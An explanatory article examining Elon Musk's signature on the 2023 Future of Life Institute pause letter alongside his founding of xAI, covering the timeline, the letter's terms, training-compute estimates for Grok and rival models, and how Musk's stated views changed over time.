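# Elon Musk's signature on the 2023 AI pause letter and the founding of xAI

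## The letter, the company and the order of events

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 12 July he announced xAI, his own laboratory, which would compete with the companies the letter addressed. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter came out.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually known as the pause letter, in 2023. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI.

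Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory in 2015 and left it in 2018. Accounts of why he left differ. Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, writes that Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla and that the OpenAI team refused. Henshall (2023), in *What to Know About Elon Musk's New AI Company, xAI*, reported for TIME that OpenAI said Musk left to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm, took a very large investment from Microsoft and, in November 2022, released the chatbot ChatGPT. By early 2023 Musk was attacking the company in public.

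### GPT-4, training and compute

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. When OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, it was the most capable model available to the public. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time.

Such a model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which the developer sets through training. The developer starts with random values and has the model predict the next fragment of some existing text. A computer then measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats across an enormous body of writing (Isaacson mentions billions of web pages). Most developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. Running the finished model doesn't require further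 training, so existing chatbots would keep working if training were halted.

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single sum or product of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training text

because each fragment costs about two operations per parameter for the guess and about four more for the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion fragments of text would therefore need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do this arithmetic in parallel, and anyone who wants to train a frontier model has to buy or rent thousands of them. That is why news of a large GPU purchase counts as evidence about a company's intentions.

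Compute is only a rough measure of ability, since better data or methods can get more out of the same number of operations, but an outsider can count it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called compute a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

### Who wrote the letter, and who signed it

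FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to FLI's FAQs, they consulted AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, along with the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

FLI does not name Musk among the people it consulted. This is not conclusive, because the słowa "such as" leave the list open and FLI is describing its own conduct. But it is the best available account, and on that account Musk signed the letter but wrote none of it. Journalists often blurred this distinction. *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story published by IndustryWeek, attributed the letter's sentences to "the billionaire Tesla chief and other luminaries". It is fair to hold Musk to what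 he endorsed by signing, but less fair to read individual phrases as clues to his private thinking.

FLI gathered the first signatures under embargo, but somebody shared the letter on social media early, and people added false names to the list, some maliciously. FLI's page is dated 22 March, but the letter reached the public about a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) linked to it in *FLI open letter*, posted on an online forum at 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum uses universal time, that was the evening of 28 March in California. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the 29th. FLI had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and now shows 31,810.

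There is no real doubt that Musk signed the letter, although some other names on the list were false. After tightening its checks, FLI said that the names at the top of the list were genuine, and Musk's is fourth, after Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman. When questioned in court three years later, Musk treated the signature as his own.

The list of signatories describes Musk as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter". It identifies several others as heads of AI companies, among them Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but Musk's entry omits X.AI, then about two weeks old. Someone reading the list in March 2023 would have taken him for a worried industrialist with an interest in AI, without guessing that he was starting a competitor to the laboratories he was asking to pause. The omission shaped how people took the signature, but it proves nothing about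 his intent, because FLI may have written the entry without asking him.

Musk also had existing ties to FLI. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the institute on 29 March as "funded and advised by Elon Musk", and AFP called it "Musk-funded" in April. These ties make it unsurprising that FLI approached him and he agreed. They don't make him the letter's author or sponsor, and FLI gives him neither role in its account of the drafting.

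### The sequence in 2023

| Date | Event | Days from the letter's date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | The Information reports that Musk is recruiting for a rival to OpenAI | −23 |
| 9 March | Musk incorporates X.AI in Nevada | −13 |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | −8 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter | 0 |
| 28 March | FLI posts the letter | +6 |
| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light; reports of GPU purchases appear the same month | +23 |
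| 12 July | Musk announces xAI | +112 |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the letter's date | +184 |
| 4 November | xAI unveils its chatbot, Grok | +227 |

Musk began recruiting for a new AI laboratory before the pause letter came out. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023), published in Fortune on 28 February, summarised a report from the day before by the technology news site The Information. Musk had been talking to AI researchers about a laboratory to compete with ChatGPT, and had approached Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Google's DeepMind, to lead it. Musk did not comment, but Babuschkin seemed to confirm the project, telling The Information that the work was at a very early stage and aimed to improve the models' reasoning and "factualness". A named participant had therefore acknowledged the plan a month before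 the letter, and anyone who followed AI news closely could have known of it, including the people at FLI.

Isaacson writes that Musk held late-night meetings at Twitter in January about charging other companies for its data, partly to keep Google and Microsoft from training their chatbots on it. In February, Musk summoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and challenged him to justify turning a donor-funded non-profit into a business. In Isaacson's account, Musk feared that AI might turn on humanity, thought that chatbots controlled by Microsoft and Google would push a political line, and resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to be left out.

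The most quoted part of Isaacson's account is a conversation in Austin. Musk texted Isaacson in March that he had important things to discuss and could only do so in person. They met at the house of Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink and the mother of two of his children. Musk had everyone leave their phones indoors because someone might use them to listen in. He asked what anyone could do to make AI safe, fell silent for a long while, and said, "I can't just sit around and do nothing." A little later he told Isaacson that he needed to focus on making AI safe and added, "That's why I'm starting an AI company."

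This is first-hand testimony from a writer who was in the room, and it is the closest thing on record to a contemporary statement of why Musk founded xAI. But Isaacson published it in September, when xAI was already public and Musk had good reason to want it seen as a safety project. Musk also knew he was talking to his biographer. Isaacson dates the text message to March but gives no day for the conversation, so it could have taken place before or after the pause letter came out. The account does establish that by about that time Musk was giving his fear of AI as his reason for starting a company to build it.

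Ronan Farrow (2023) gives a less favorable account of the same weeks in *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, a long New Yorker profile published in August. Farrow writes that while Musk was endorsing a pause, he was building xAI and recruiting from major competitors, including OpenAI. He also reports that Musk contacted the leadership of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and completed xAI's registrations in the month the letter circulated. The Nevada filing confirms the registration, and the February reports support the claim about recruiting. For the contact with Nvidia, Farrow relies on one unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation. Musk declined to answer questions for the article.

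In April, Insider reported that Musk had bought thousands of processors, which gives some independent support for the interest in chips. Henshall later put the number at roughly 10,000 GPUs. AFP, summarizing the Insider story, linked them to an AI project at Twitter, whereas Henshall mentions them in the same sentence as xAI's incorporation. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since Musk controlled both companies, but it means the purchase alone can't show how far along xAI was. The purchase became public in April, but these accounts don't include the date of the order.

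Also in April, according to Isaacson, Musk gave Babuschkin's team three goals. The first was a program that would complete computer code. The second was a chatbot to rival OpenAI's GPT series, meant to be politically neutral. The third was an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. It would "reason" and pursue truth. By then the letter had been public for a month at most. Musk also talked about founding a new AI organisation in a Fox News interview that month.

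xAI formally announced itself on 12 July, with a website that gave its purpose as understanding "the true nature of the universe". Henshall lists a team from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla, with Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. The six-month pause would have ended on 22 September, or on 28 September counting from the day the letter was posted. xAI unveiled Grok on 4 November, about six weeks after the earlier date. The company therefore spent what would have been the pause hiring, buying hardware and building a model. Whether any of this was work the signatories had asked laboratories to stop depends on the letter's exact terms.

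### Founding first, signing second

Musk founded xAI before he signed the letter, although the story is usually told in the opposite order.

People make this mistake because the public learned of the two acts in reverse order. The letter made headlines at the end of March, the Nevada filing surfaced in mid-April, and the announcement came in July. An early example of the confusion is AFP's story of 17 April, which opens by saying that Musk founded the company "despite recently calling for" a pause, as if the call came first. Further down, the story correctly puts the founding before the signature, but it somewhat overstates the gap as "several weeks". The company was founded 13 days before the date on the letter and 19 days before the letter's release.

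The wrong order was still being reported three years later. In spring 2026 Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, over its change from a non-profit to a profit-making company, came to trial in Oakland, California. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued the suit was meant to hobble a competitor to xAI. On 30 April William Savitt, cross-examining, asked Musk about the pause letter. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in live updates for The Verge, wrote that Musk had signed it "shortly before he incorporated his own xAI" and that Savitt asked why he had not disclosed the fact. Musk replied that the letter was non-binding and had hundreds of other signatories. Savitt's question is stronger with the dates in the right order, because xAI was already registered by the time of the letter and Musk could have disclosed it.

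Nobody has established the day Musk signed, and FLI was collecting names before it published the letter. But the letter's text suggests that he signed after X.AI was incorporated in Nevada. Its central demand refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released five days after the incorporation, and a footnote cites an ABC News interview with Altman from 16 March. Unless Musk signed an earlier draft and FLI added these references afterwards, he can't have signed before the middle of the month.

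The incorporation alone is weak evidence that Musk had decided to build an AI laboratory. Registering a company is cheap and quick, and he was creating other corporate shells around the same time, including the one into which he merged Twitter. He could have filed in Nevada with only a vague idea that he might have dropped. The February recruiting makes it hard to read the filing that way. By 9 March he had spent some weeks trying to hire researchers for a laboratory whose purpose one of them had described to a reporter. He had not yet trained a model, and perhaps had not yet bought the chips, but he seems to have decided to try before the letter existed.

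It is also unclear who at FLI approached Musk, whether anyone there asked about the February reports, and whether he told them about the company. Nor is it clear how much thought he gave to signing. Signing an open letter can take a minute, and every interpretation of the case has to assume something about what it meant to him.

Musk's actions can be read in three ways. The first is hypocrisy: he said that laboratories should stop, but without the commitment his signature implied. The second is a changed judgement: he meant the call for a pause when he made it, then revised his beliefs for a reason before deciding to build. The third is the no-rules bet: he thought that a joint pause binding all the key developers at once would be best but was not going to happen, so he joined the race while still asking for rules. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) quotes him from the time of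 xAI's launch as saying that a pause did not "seem realistic".

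## What the letter asked and whether xAI broke it

xAI spent the six months of the proposed pause hiring, buying chips and training models, so it looks at first as if Musk broke the terms he had just endorsed. On a literal reading he didn't. Whether he broke the letter's purpose is harder to settle.

### The terms

The letter called on "all AI labs" and made no exception for new ones, so on a plain reading it covered xAI. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute gave a narrower reading, saying the call was meant for "a very small pool of actors" able to train such systems. On that reading, the call didn't yet apply to xAI, which had no model. But the institute also said the FAQs do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so they are good evidence of what the drafters meant but weaker evidence of what Musk thought he was signing.

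The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months". It gave no other duration, so a laboratory that stopped for six months would have done what the signatories asked. A strict critic could argue that the obligation continued past September 2023, because the letter set no end date and nobody had yet written the shared safety rules that the pause was for. The text doesn't quite support that reading, although FLI conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months.

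"More powerful than GPT-4" is the vaguest term. FLI suggested measuring power by training compute but named no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took. So in March 2023 no other laboratory could have said exactly where the limit was. On this point, Altman was right to complain that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

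The letter called for a joint pause that was "public and verifiable" and would "include all key actors". FLI reasoned that the leading companies might like to stop but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If the companies could not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

In the letter published by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories disclaimed any "pause on AI development in general" and called only for a retreat from a "dangerous race" to build ever larger, opaque models with unplanned abilities ("emergent capabilities"). They wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, and they wanted laboratories and outside experts to agree on safety rules that independent auditors would enforce. They did not ask anyone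 to refrain from founding a company, hiring researchers, buying processors or training a model weaker than GPT-4. They wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability", which might have included the thousands of GPUs that Musk had reportedly bought, but they did not ask for such pools to be banned.

### What a signature commits someone to

Signing the letter might commit a person to obeying a joint pause if one came, to holding back alone if none came, or to staying out of the AI race altogether. People who call Musk inconsistent tend to confuse these commitments, and the letter's text supports some of them far more than others.

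The clearest commitment is to obey a joint pause. If the key developers had agreed to stop, or governments had forced them to, a signatory who kept training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have broken his word under any interpretation of what signing meant. No such pause happened, so Musk never had the chance to break this commitment.

The letter gives less support for unilateral restraint, where one developer stops while the others continue. Wanting a rule for everybody doesn't oblige anyone to follow it alone, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. The word "immediately" counts somewhat against this reading, since a laboratory that stops immediately may have to stop before the others do.

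The letter has no clause against entering the AI race. The case that signing it implied such a commitment rests on its description of laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and its statement that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making the decisions. Readers could fairly infer from Musk's signature that he would rather not see another billionaire start another laboratory, but he made no promise not to start one.

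In court in 2026, Musk replied that the letter was non-binding. This is legally correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an open letter publicly states what its signatories think people ought to do, and readers can hold them to it without a contract.

### How far xAI got by September 2023

The company's own account of the period is in xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), which it posted at the chatbot's launch in November. xAI trained a prototype, Grok-0, after announcing itself in July, and it describes no earlier training run. Grok-0 had 33 billion parameters and took half the training resources of LLaMA 2 70B, a model from Meta. Meta's model had 70 billion parameters and about two trillion fragments of training text, so the rule of thumb gives

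6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

and Grok-0 took roughly 4 × 10²³. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-0 therefore used about 2 per cent as much.

Grok-1, the model behind the first public version of Grok, was much larger. xAI called that version the best it could do with two months of training. Counting back from early November, the main run began around the start of September, so most of it fell after the six months had run out. Epoch's database table, *Compute-intensive models*, lists Grok-1 at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14 per cent of the figure for GPT-4. Epoch based its estimate partly on xAI's statement that only models with far more data and compute beat Grok-1. Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and GPT-4 all outscored it on xAI's own tests, so Grok-1 presumably used less compute than any of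 them.

| Model | Developer | Date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.35 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.18 |
| Grok-0 | xAI | after 12 July 2023 | about 4 × 10²³ | 0.02 |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November 2023 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.14 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.48 |
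| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Grok-1.5 | xAI | March 2024 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.44 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

Most of these figures are rough. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if GPT-4 was at the bottom of that range, Grok-1 would have used only about 35 per cent as much compute.

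Grok-1 also scored lower than GPT-4 in tests reported by xAI. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, Grok-1 scored 73.0 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4. On MATH, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 23.9 and 42.5. Grok-1 came closest on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with 63.2 against 67. Models may have seen the questions in these public tests during training, so xAI also hand-graded answers to a Hungarian school-leaving exam published after it had collected its data. Grok-1 got 59 per cent and GPT-4 got 68. xAI did not train a model "more powerful than GPT-4" during the six months, whichever meaning one gives to the phrase.

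xAI probably couldn't have matched GPT-4's training compute before the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended on 22 September. If two months of training used 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cluster would have needed more than fourteen months to reach GPT-4's total, and xAI launched only about ten weeks before that date. More chips would have shortened the run, but getting it down to ten weeks would have been hard. Musk gave up nothing by staying under the limit in 2023, so his compliance is not evidence of restraint.

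The first xAI model trained with more compute than GPT-4 was Grok-2, released on 13 August 2024, nearly eleven months after the proposed pause would have ended. Epoch's estimate relies partly on xAI's own statement that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4, so the ranking is more certain than the exact figures. The estimate for Grok-1.5 is more doubtful, because Epoch took the geometric mean of its numbers for Grok-1 and Grok-2. The result falls just inside the lower end of the range for GPT-4. But Grok-1.5 came out in March 2024, also after the pause would have ended, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

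The signatories asked laboratories to stop training, which comes before release, so the date training began is a better test than the release date. In November 2023, xAI announced that it was still "preparing for our next jump in model capabilities", so it is very unlikely to have begun training Grok-2 by September.

xAI did not meet, even in form, the letter's demand that the pause be public and verifiable. Its announcement did not mention the letter or pledge to stay below GPT-4, so outsiders could not see or verify its compliance at the time. However, the letter called for a joint pause by all the key laboratories, and there was none for xAI to join.

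### The objection from purpose

Critics noticed early that judging Musk by the letter's literal terms was lenient. *Grok This*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the launch, concedes that Grok did not breach the letter, because seven months had passed and the model was weaker than GPT-4, but treats this point as pedantic. It argues that anyone who truly shared the signatories' worry about a dangerous race would not launch a chatbot promoted for its "spicy" and "rebellious" answers.

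The rest of xAI's announcement is better evidence of a conflict with the letter than Grok's tone is. A cheeky chatbot less capable than GPT-4 is not what the signatories meant by an unpredictable model with emergent capabilities. But six weeks after the proposed pause would have ended, xAI was trying to overtake the leading laboratories as fast as it could. It called Grok-1 its "frontier LLM", compared it with rivals test by test, advertised its "rapid progress" and was preparing training runs on tens of thousands of chips. The signatories had wanted laboratories to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable, with outsiders checking that confidence, and xAI described no outside review.

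In xAI's favour, the same announcement lists research on helping people use tools to supervise models, on formal proofs that code is correct, and on resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. This is close to the work the signatories wanted laboratories to turn to. xAI also promised to work towards safeguards against catastrophic misuse. But research plans are easy to announce in a product launch, and this announcement also included a plan to scale up.

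The strength of the objection depends on the purpose of the pause. If FLI mainly wanted to stop models from advancing beyond GPT-4, xAI did little damage in 2023. It was behind the leaders, and Epoch's estimates show Google moving well past GPT-4 in December with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A model that size takes months to build, so Google may well have been training it during the six months. If FLI wanted to end the competition itself, a well-funded newcomer works against that aim as soon as it starts hiring, because the leaders can see it coming. When Grok launched, the NZ Herald wrote that new entrants were already eating into OpenAI's lead.

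The letter supports both aims. But it attributes laboratories' lack of careful planning to the race, and FLI argues for a joint pause on the grounds that it would relieve competitive pressure. The better reading is therefore that Musk kept to the letter's terms but worked against its purpose, if an extra competitor makes the race worse, which is open to dispute.

### Who would have gained from a pause

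OpenAI has offered a harsher explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024, answering Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he wanted to exploit someone else's work so that xAI could catch up. OpenAI (2025) extended that charge from the lawsuit to the pause letter in counterclaims filed on 9 April of that year. It pointed out that Musk backed the pause days after quietly incorporating xAI, and alleged that the effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

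A counterclaim is one party's case against an opponent. OpenAI's accuses Musk of a self-interested motive by placing the sentence within an alleged campaign to "clear the field for himself", though the sentence itself concerns the pause's effect. The jury that sided with OpenAI in 2026 didn't settle the question of motive. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the defence argued that Musk had known of and supported the plans for a for-profit arm, and that he had sued too late.

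Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. OpenAI said in its filing that GPT-4 took 67 times the compute of GPT-3, which was released a little under three years earlier. That is a similar rate, about 4.6-fold a year, but it may not be independent confirmation, because OpenAI's lawyers may have used Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. GPT-3's compute can be calculated from its 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text, and 67 times the result is almost exactly Epoch's figure.

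If compute grows fivefold a year, six months of growth multiplies it by √5, or about 2.2. Without a pause, the trend from GPT-4 reaches about 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by early November 2023, about twenty times Grok-1's compute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which came a month later, fits that trend reasonably well. With a six-month pause, the figure is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nine times Grok-1's. The pause would have narrowed the gap considerably, but xAI would still have been far behind.

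The estimate in months is similar. xAI passed GPT-4 seventeen months after OpenAI released it. If a halt had delayed the leaders by six full months and xAI not at all, it would have cut that lag to eleven months, or by about a third. Both estimates err in favor of OpenAI's allegation, because a paused laboratory could have kept buying chips, collecting data and testing ideas on smaller models, then started a bigger training run as soon as the halt ended.

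FLI's FAQs said that six months is "not long enough" for others to catch up. FLI was answering a question about rival countries, not about a signatory's new company, but the compute figures support the claim for xAI. They support it less well for laboratories that were already closer to GPT-4. PaLM 2 had used about a third of GPT-4's compute by May 2023, and Inflection-2 about half by November. If the leaders had stayed at GPT-4's level, Google or Inflection could have nearly caught up. OpenAI singled out Musk with the phrase "most notably Musk", but judging by compute, he had less to gain from a pause than several other competitors.

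The letter's "at least 6 months" allowed for a longer pause, which would have helped xAI more, since it didn't reach GPT-4's level until the summer of 2024. But a pause that long would have stopped xAI at that level along with everyone else, and the audits, liability rules and compute tracking that the signatories wanted would have applied to it too. xAI caught up without any pause. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

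Statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also make the allegation harder to support. On 13 April 2023 he told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", as The Decoder (2023) reported. If that was true, a ban on training above GPT-4 would have stopped little at OpenAI that spring. Altman said the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4". Meyer (2023) also quoted him in Fortune that month as saying that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways". A limit based on compute would have left much of that work unrestricted.

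OpenAI's later releases are consistent with this. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, less than twice as much as GPT-4. It inferred the figure from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch's own checks, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Still, these estimates give no sign that OpenAI was about to start a huge training run when the letter came out.

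Altman had reason to play down the next model, since he was answering people who wanted him to stop, and "some time" could mean less than six months. He spoke two weeks after the letter's release, too late to have informed anyone who signed at the start. He said an earlier version of the letter stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The Decoder noted that his denial conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. Someone signing in March could therefore have believed that a pause would interrupt GPT-5's training. The real benefit to xAI would have been modest, but Musk may have expected a larger one.

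## What Musk believed and whether he changed his mind

Musk has explained his signature several times, mostly saying that he expected nothing to come of it. On 16 June 2023 he told the VivaTech conference in Paris, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He said he signed because he wanted to state "for the record" that he thought there should be one. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reports that he also repeated his call for strong regulation and warned of a possible catastrophe. At the time, the Nevada filing had been public for two months, and xAI's announcement was almost four weeks away.

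Musk's best-known remark about pausing dates from 12 July, the day xAI was announced. He made it in an hour-long Twitter talk with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, not in the company's launch discussion two days later. He said he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he decided "as a result" to "grow an AI in a good way". The words "as a result" are the reporter's, and in the quoted remarks Musk doesn't say that he first found a pause unrealistic and then decided to build.

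In the same conversation, NBC San Diego reports, he said officials should study AI for a few years before starting to oversee it. That is far slower than the government moratorium the letter proposed as a fallback. Musk had either become less keen on a moratorium since March or never cared much for it.

In the launch discussion on 14 July, Musk said that artificial general intelligence looked as if it was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant" (Fortune, 2023), and a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. Hawley, in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, reports that he added that a participant could offer a better alternative to Google DeepMind and to OpenAI with Microsoft. He still wanted some regulatory oversight, which he called "better than nothing". In November 2023, the month xAI unveiled Grok, he said he had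 signed the letter knowing it was futile, because he wanted to be on record.

His later remarks vary a good deal in tone. In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*). In July 2025 he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, treats this as news, but Musk had said much the same at VivaTech two years earlier. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Katie Miller that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants. "I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't," he said (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025, *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity*). He also said he had had nightmares about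 AI many days in a row.

By July 2026 Musk's advice was to "enjoy the ride" (The News International, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*, 2026). Two months later he again supported slowing AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an article arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026).

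From June 2023 to September 2026, Musk kept saying that slower AI development would be better. He also predicted, in 2023 and again in 2025, that it would not slow down. His mood about this moved between dread and cheerful resignation, sometimes within a few months.

### Four marks of a changed judgement

McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens,'*, called Musk's relationship with AI "famously hot-and-cold", citing his signing of the letter in March and his launch of xAI in July as an example. One natural reading of these public events is that Musk asked for a pause, didn't get it, changed his mind and joined in.

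Musk's move from signing the pause letter to founding xAI should meet four conditions to count as a change of judgement and not just of behaviour. He must have believed something different before. He must have had a reason to revise that belief, such as new evidence. He must have revised it after he called for a pause and before he decided to build. And he should have acknowledged the change somewhere, at least in part. The last condition is the weakest, since people often change their minds without telling anyone. The timing is the strictest, because a belief he revised after he started building cannot be why he started.

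The order of events is also the clearest evidence against the simple story that Musk signed the letter and then changed his mind. He was recruiting for the laboratory in February and had incorporated it by 9 March. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a study of the letter's early signatories, write that FLI collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry "weeks before the letter was published". If Musk saw an early draft and was among the very first to sign, he could conceivably have signed before the incorporation. But to have signed before he began recruiting, he would have needed to sign in February or earlier, and nobody has suggested that he did.

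The other signs of a change of mind are mostly missing too. If Musk thought in March that nobody would agree to a pause, he had no new evidence to respond to when the laboratories refused. He also kept his belief that a pause would be good, and repeated it on the day xAI launched. He has said that he wanted a pause all along and never expected one, and he has never said that he was wrong to think laboratories should hold back.

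Two of these points depend on Musk's own account of what he expected, which he may have adjusted afterwards. If he did hope for a pause in March, he would have had a belief to abandon and a reason to abandon it. But the company would still have come first, so the dates alone are enough to reject the simple story that he changed his mind and then founded it.

### An earlier change?

Musk started out warning about AI, and he may have changed his mind and moved to building it well before the letter. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, put one of his old warnings next to the news of xAI's launch, and the contrast seems to need explaining.

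Even in the early years, though, Musk was also involved in AI. Isaacson traces Musk's fear of AI to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, who told him that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. At the end of 2013, when he learned that Google planned to buy the company, he and a friend tried to raise the money to stop the deal, but failed. Google then set up a safety council that included Musk. It met once, and he decided it was worthless.

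Musk next urged President Obama to regulate AI, in a one-to-one meeting in 2015. Isaacson dates the meeting to May, while Fortune (2023) mentions a dinner in February. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk concluded that the president would not act. He then turned to Altman, and they founded OpenAI that December.

This episode comes closer to a changed judgement than anything in 2023. Musk had hoped that officials would act, learned that they would not, and then founded a laboratory, a sequence he has described himself. But the episode supports only a fairly modest conclusion, that he moved in 2015 from investing in a laboratory to founding one. He had already bought into an AI company and tried to keep another buyer from getting it, so he was not going from opposing AI development to joining it.

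Musk's break with OpenAI involved a larger change of mind, but about who should control AI. In 2015 he and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems under large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They settled on many, because the systems could check one another. Musk told Isaacson they had wanted something "not controlled by any one person or corporation". But OpenAI's timeline of the dispute says that in autumn 2017 he demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. By January 2018 he was saying that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and he resigned as co-chair the next month. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) says that when he left, he declared he would pursue AI at Tesla instead.

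OpenAI is Musk's opponent in court and chose what to put in that timeline. But Isaacson, who is much friendlier to Musk, also reports the attempt to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and Musk himself gave a motive in an email to Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. Musk wrote that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as an effective counterweight to DeepMind and had decided to attempt one through Tesla. OpenAI's lawyer showed the email at the 2026 trial, according to The Verge's *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*.

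So between 2015 and 2018 Musk does seem to have stopped believing that a non-profit outside his control could balance Google, and his reason seems to have come before the change. At the trial he partly acknowledged the drawback of the alternative. Asked whether running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk, he said that it creates some, and when the lawyer asked whether xAI therefore suffers from that risk, he answered "Yes" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). He maintained that he objected only to turning a non-profit into a for-profit company.

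This explains why xAI is a company under Musk's control while OpenAI began as a charity. It doesn't explain the pause letter, because he had already changed his mind on that question five years before he signed. He also kept working on AI in the meantime. Isaacson lists self-driving cars, the Optimus robot, the Dojo supercomputer and Neuralink's brain implants among the projects he pushed after the break. In 2023, Musk returned to the narrower field of general-purpose models like OpenAI's.

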